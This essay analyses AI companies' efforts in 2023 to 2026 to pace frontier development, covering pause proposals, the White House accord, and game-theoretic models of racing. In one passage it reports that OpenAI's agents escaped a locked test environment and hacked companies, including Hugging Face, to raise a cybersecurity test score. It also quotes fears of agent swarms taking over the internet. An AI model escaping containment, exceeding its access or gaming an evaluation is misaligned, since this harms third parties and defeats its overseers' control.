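thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth much. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it changed the policy openly and before the situation it feared had arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, but also that it did not lower any existing safeguards. Both sides have a point. Openness is better than a secret breach, but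 a promise that a company can withdraw as its cost comes into view cannot give rivals much confidence. A board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast," Semafor reported. In the models, being tied to the mast is what makes a promise useful.

The revision did make Anthropic's conduct easier for rivals to observe. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and some of those it uses only internally, and outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. But rivals would get this information with a lag of several months, and Anthropic had promised less for them to check.

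### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures soon afterward, and the institute's count later passed 134,000. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did not sign.

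This proposal avoided two weaknesses of the 2023 letter. It had no end date, so companies would have no approaching deadline to prompt them to abandon it early, and a prohibition would bind them all, so none would have to trust its rivals to hold back. It would also restrict companies more, because one that hoped to build superintelligence first could not build it at all while the prohibition lasted, instead of building it a few months late. The statement left open who would decide that a consensus existed. It also left open how anyone would recognize forbidden work, since the same research might lead to a better product or to superintelligence.

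Leaders who didn't sign may still have been worried. In Gan's model, worried companies would welcome a rule that slowed all of them, but a leader might support a temporary pause and oppose an indefinite prohibition, or doubt that China would obey one. Three months later, Hassabis said at Davos that he thought he would advocate a pause if every other company would join.

### How much credit the models deserve

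The table lists what each episode supplied of the conditions that the models require, and what they would have predicted.

| Episode | Perceived danger | Observation | Rivals bound | Credible response to a breach | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | High for some leaders, low for others | No inspector | None | None | Racing |
| Promises to halt, 2023–24 | Depends on ambiguous tests | Mostly the company's own reports | Each bound only itself | None | Companies keep cheap promises and revise costly ones |
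| Clauses about rivals, 2025–26 | As above | Some public reporting | Only if the others are careful too | Limited relaxation of safeguards | All careful or none; none if trust is low |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | High among signers | No method | None until governments act | None until governments act | No change in conduct |

The predictions fit what happened, but the racing is only weak evidence for the models, because nearly all of them predict it when companies can't detect a breach or respond to it. If one model gave racing a 95 percent chance in 2023 and another gave it 85 percent, seeing the companies race should raise the odds in favor of the first by only about 12 percent. A pause would have tripled the odds in favor of the second. A much simpler theory, that the companies wanted to make money and didn't believe the warnings, also predicts racing.

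The companies' explanations also don't establish whether they would have paused if their rivals had. Pichai in 2023 and Kaplan in 2026 both pointed to rivals that would not stop. A company in a stag hunt, which would pause if its rivals did, would give that reason, but a company that would race in any case could use it as an excuse. To tell the two apart, someone would have to offer the company a pause that its rivals had verifiably joined, and nobody did so in these years.

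The changes in the promises are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their precautions depend on their rivals' conduct, which moved them toward the conditional commitments that Han and colleagues studied in 2021. If companies ignored the danger altogether, there would be no particular reason to expect such clauses, though a company might also write them to look responsible. Han and colleagues assumed that someone could punish a signer that cheated, but the companies had not created any such penalty.

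## The slowdown that companies endorsed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the leaders of AI companies began asking for the coordination that outsiders had urged since 2023. On June 4, a few months after withdrawing its promise to pause alone, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The proposal is compatible with the withdrawal, since any company in a stag hunt would prefer to pause only if the others did too.

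### OpenAI's halts and the employees' statement

OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer, but not as part of an agreement. On July 21 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. The agents had then hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, but Axios doesn't report for how long or for which models.

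A second halt apparently took place in September. In an essay on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). How long this halt lasted is also unclear, and the essay named no outside verifier. Rivals who learned of it two months later could not have checked or matched it at the time.

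The July statement by AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had much more powerful supporters than the 2023 letter. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement by the time it had 1,224 signatories, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

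John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, common knowledge can ease the mutual doubt that prevents a pause. But the signatories only asked the government to help develop tools for slowing down later, so signing required little of their companies and should have reduced that doubt only slightly.

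### Amodei's plan and the replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

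Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of advanced AI. Today's models are far more useful for this research, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it raises g, the speed of safety research relative to the companies' top speed. But Amodei also argued that the top speed had jumped. If safety research had not sped up as much, g would have fallen and pacing would have become harder to sustain.

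He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

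Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

The heads of rival companies replied within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" and attached no conditions. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier." He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hassabis thought the direction was right but said "the details need working through."

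This was a big change from 2023, when Musk was the only one of the four to sign the call for a pause. But none of the three replies included a speed, a start date or a test rivals could use to check whether its author had kept his word.

The proposal also had powerful opponents. ABC News listed President Trump's resistance among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, dissented, and Washington called the idea a hoax, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage.

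### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

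1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal team and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on the speed of development. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026)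 notes that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. Gan also asks what would happen if the accord led every company to spend more of its computing power on safety:

| Computing power for safety | Computing power racing companies put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
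|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% (the maximum) | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share to 25 percent cuts the risk only to 53.6 percent, partly because the companies then race harder. By the paper's formulas, the risk would fall to about 46 percent if the companies kept capability research at 50 percent, so their speeding up cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining gap between racing and the common rule comes from how fast the companies were already going.

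Gan's prediction about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Companies in the model can't respond to one another, so audits can't affect the pace. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an auditor who quickly reported a breach could keep companies to an agreed speed. The accord might prepare for such an arrangement by giving every company an auditor and a regular meeting with its rivals. However, the signatories haven't agreed on a speed for the auditors to check, and they don't have to publish the audit results.

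### What the companies did that autumn

Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked them first and second. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Both companies also announced steps that could slow them down. Amodei described Anthropic's steps on November 30 in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh notes that Amodei presented them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Google, Meta and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, don't appear to have announced comparable limits by early December.

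| Step | What it slows | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January | A major training run, by six weeks or more | Embedded evaluators could confirm it |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | AI's contribution to capability research | Embedded evaluators could confirm it |
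| Anthropic moves dozens of technical staff, and then over 100 more, to safety and security | Capability research, by an unknown amount | Evaluators could see who works on what |
| Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models | Customers' access, but not necessarily research | Anyone can see it |
| OpenAI pauses its top models' training and evaluation in September | Training, for an unclear length of time | OpenAI named no verifier |
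| OpenAI postpones its sale of shares to the public | Nothing directly | Anyone can see it |

OpenAI's postponement of its public offering could ease the pressure from public investors, and Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions." But Basu notes that OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which could pay for faster development. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most of any company on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

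The 14-day wait may be the first limit that a leading developer has put on its own automated AI research, but it is very small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if the world were six generations of Claude away from losing control, and progress stopped during each wait, the waits would delay that loss by a total of 84 days.

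The real delay would be even shorter, because the previous model can keep doing research during the wait. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, it does 14 days of the old model's work in just under 12, so a 14-day wait sets research back a little over two days. If the new model doubles the speed, the delay is seven days. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would set research back 10 to 15 days with a 20 percent speedup and 30 to 45 days with a doubling. Even a short wait gives the company time to test a model before it influences its successor.

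The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei called it "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports. In the earlier logit contest against one equal rival, falling six weeks behind lowers a company's chance of winning from 50 percent to:

- 47 percent if each month of lead has little effect (k = 0.075)
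- 33 percent if each month matters a good deal (k = 0.5)
- 6 percent if each month is almost decisive (k = 2)

A company that believed the last figure would be unlikely to volunteer for the delay. Anthropic's leaders probably either think a few weeks wouldn't decide the contest at this stage or care enough about safety to accept the loss. The delay may also set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models in the meantime. Some of the extra work also has commercial value. The delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

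Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although in Gan's model a company that delays alone by six weeks loses just under 4 percent of its expected value, before counting the danger it avoids. One morning's trading can't show how much a delay costs, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

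### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit for every developer, based partly on pretraining loss. The companies would agree not to go past it until researchers reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI's behavior. Lower loss means that a model predicts text better. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

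Companies would first have to agree on how to measure loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well. If one divides it into 130 tokens and has a loss of 0.76 per token, the other, with 180 tokens, has a loss of 0.55 per token. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but each company tests its models on its own private code, so they would also need a shared test.

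A shared test would still miss improvements from training after pretraining. By Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a simple version of this limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing, partly because developers could game it.

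A ceiling stops the leading company first and lets others catch up, whereas an equal waiting period for every company leaves the gaps between them roughly unchanged. OpenAI, whose best public model ranked second in November, proposed a ceiling, and Anthropic, whose model ranked first, proposed a waiting period. Each proposal suited the company that made it, although that may be a coincidence. Amodei also wants the law to block models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match, which could hold back a leader too.

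### Why new releases don't prove that nobody slowed

The November releases are weak evidence about whether companies had slowed down since September. Developers may spend months testing and preparing a model after training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so a company that stopped all new training in September could still have released a finished model in November. Anthropic's delay affects a model whose pretraining would have only just begun that month, so its effect on releases can't appear until 2027.

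Suppose a company that slowed in September had a 90 percent chance of releasing a new model that autumn, and a company that kept racing had a 95 percent chance. Seeing a company release a model would then raise the odds that it was still racing by only about 6 percent.

A company can also slow down relative to what it would otherwise have done and still go faster than before. If AI's help would have made its research two and a half times as fast as last year, and the company held it to twice as fast, its models would still arrive sooner than at last year's pace. Conversely, Anthropic's pause in general releases would not slow its research if it kept using new models internally, and chips freed from serving customers could even speed that research up. The share of computing power that goes to capability research and the starting dates of training runs would be better evidence of a slowdown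 than release dates, and embedded evaluators could report both.

### The conditions and the outcome

The table sets the main conditions for a stable slowdown against the position in early December.

| Condition | Status and evidence | Prediction if it is unmet | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived hazard high enough | **Unknown.** Four leaders endorsed slowing, but no company has weighed the danger against the profit from going faster | Companies race even if their rivals slow | Warnings and new models in the same months |
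| Size of the prize small enough | **Unknown.** Investors are paying huge sums, but nobody knows how much more the winner will get than the runner-up | Companies accept only short delays | Delays of days or weeks, where the length is known |
| Detection lag short enough | **Unmet.** Anthropic has embedded evaluators and OpenAI has promised them, but nobody monitors the whole industry | Companies can't rely on one another's promises | Companies announced some halts after they had begun |
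| Number bound large enough | **Unmet.** Five developers signed the accord, but no shared limit on speed binds any of them | One company's restraint has a limited effect | No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's waiting period |
| Credible response to a breach | **Unmet.** The companies could speed up again, but they have no agreed pace to enforce | Racing continues | No sign of a joint slowdown |
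| Legality of an agreement | **Unmet.** The companies have no antitrust waiver, and subscribers have sued | Companies act separately and avoid contracts | Separate steps and public proposals |

As the models predict, no joint slowdown occurred, even with the accord. But none of the six conditions is clearly met, so the episode can't show which matters most.

Anthropic's delay is roughly consistent with Gan's model, even though a company that stops alone loses ground. In the model, a racing company has already chosen the speed at which the danger avoided by a little more delay roughly balances the ground lost, so a short delay leaves it barely worse off overall. A unilateral stop of a year would be much harder to explain with the model.

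### Sincerity, self-interest and timing

The leaders may sincerely want to slow down but be unable to do so alone. If so, we would expect them to take small steps by themselves, offer larger ones on condition that rivals match them, and accept a joint limit once someone can verify it. Anthropic's 14 days alone and 60 to 90 days for everyone fit this pattern. OpenAI's publication of its loss figures fits too, since Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Häggström finds the conditional offer morally unacceptable, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. This moral objection is compatible with the models' predictions of how companies will behave.

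Critics suspect that established companies endorsed a slowdown to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. The companies also had political reasons to support a slowdown. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

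If the companies are motivated mainly by self-interest, they should favor rules that preserve their ranking and burden newcomers, and they should lose interest when the threat of regulation recedes. The evidence is mixed. Amodei wants tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors. But his proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most newcomers would be exempt. He also opposes shielding AI companies from stricter state laws or existing liability, which Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies behind Anthropic also support the slowdown, which is hard to explain as an attempt to preserve Anthropic's lead, although all of these companies might gain from keeping others out.

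Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's strategy pushes its rivals to go faster, even if no one acts in bad faith. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top." This requires staying at the frontier, and Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

It may also be too early to see a slowdown, because results are published with a delay. If so, evaluators should find a smaller share of computing power going to capability research in the first half of 2027, and the next generation of models should arrive later than the companies had planned. If evaluators find no such change, the publishing delay will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of a visible slowdown.

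These explanations can all be partly true, because a leader may sincerely fear AI and also profit from a slowdown. A verified joint offer would help distinguish them. Suppose every leading developer could adopt a 60-day waiting period, with the same evaluators at each company and a ceiling that let the others catch up with the leader. A company whose only reason not to slow down was fear of its rivals should accept. A leader that mainly wanted to protect its position should object to the ceiling, and a company that saw little danger should object to both the ceiling and the waiting period.

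Anthropic will face a smaller test first. It has said it will extend the delay to its next model if its safety and security work isn't satisfactory by January, when its rivals may be about to overtake it.
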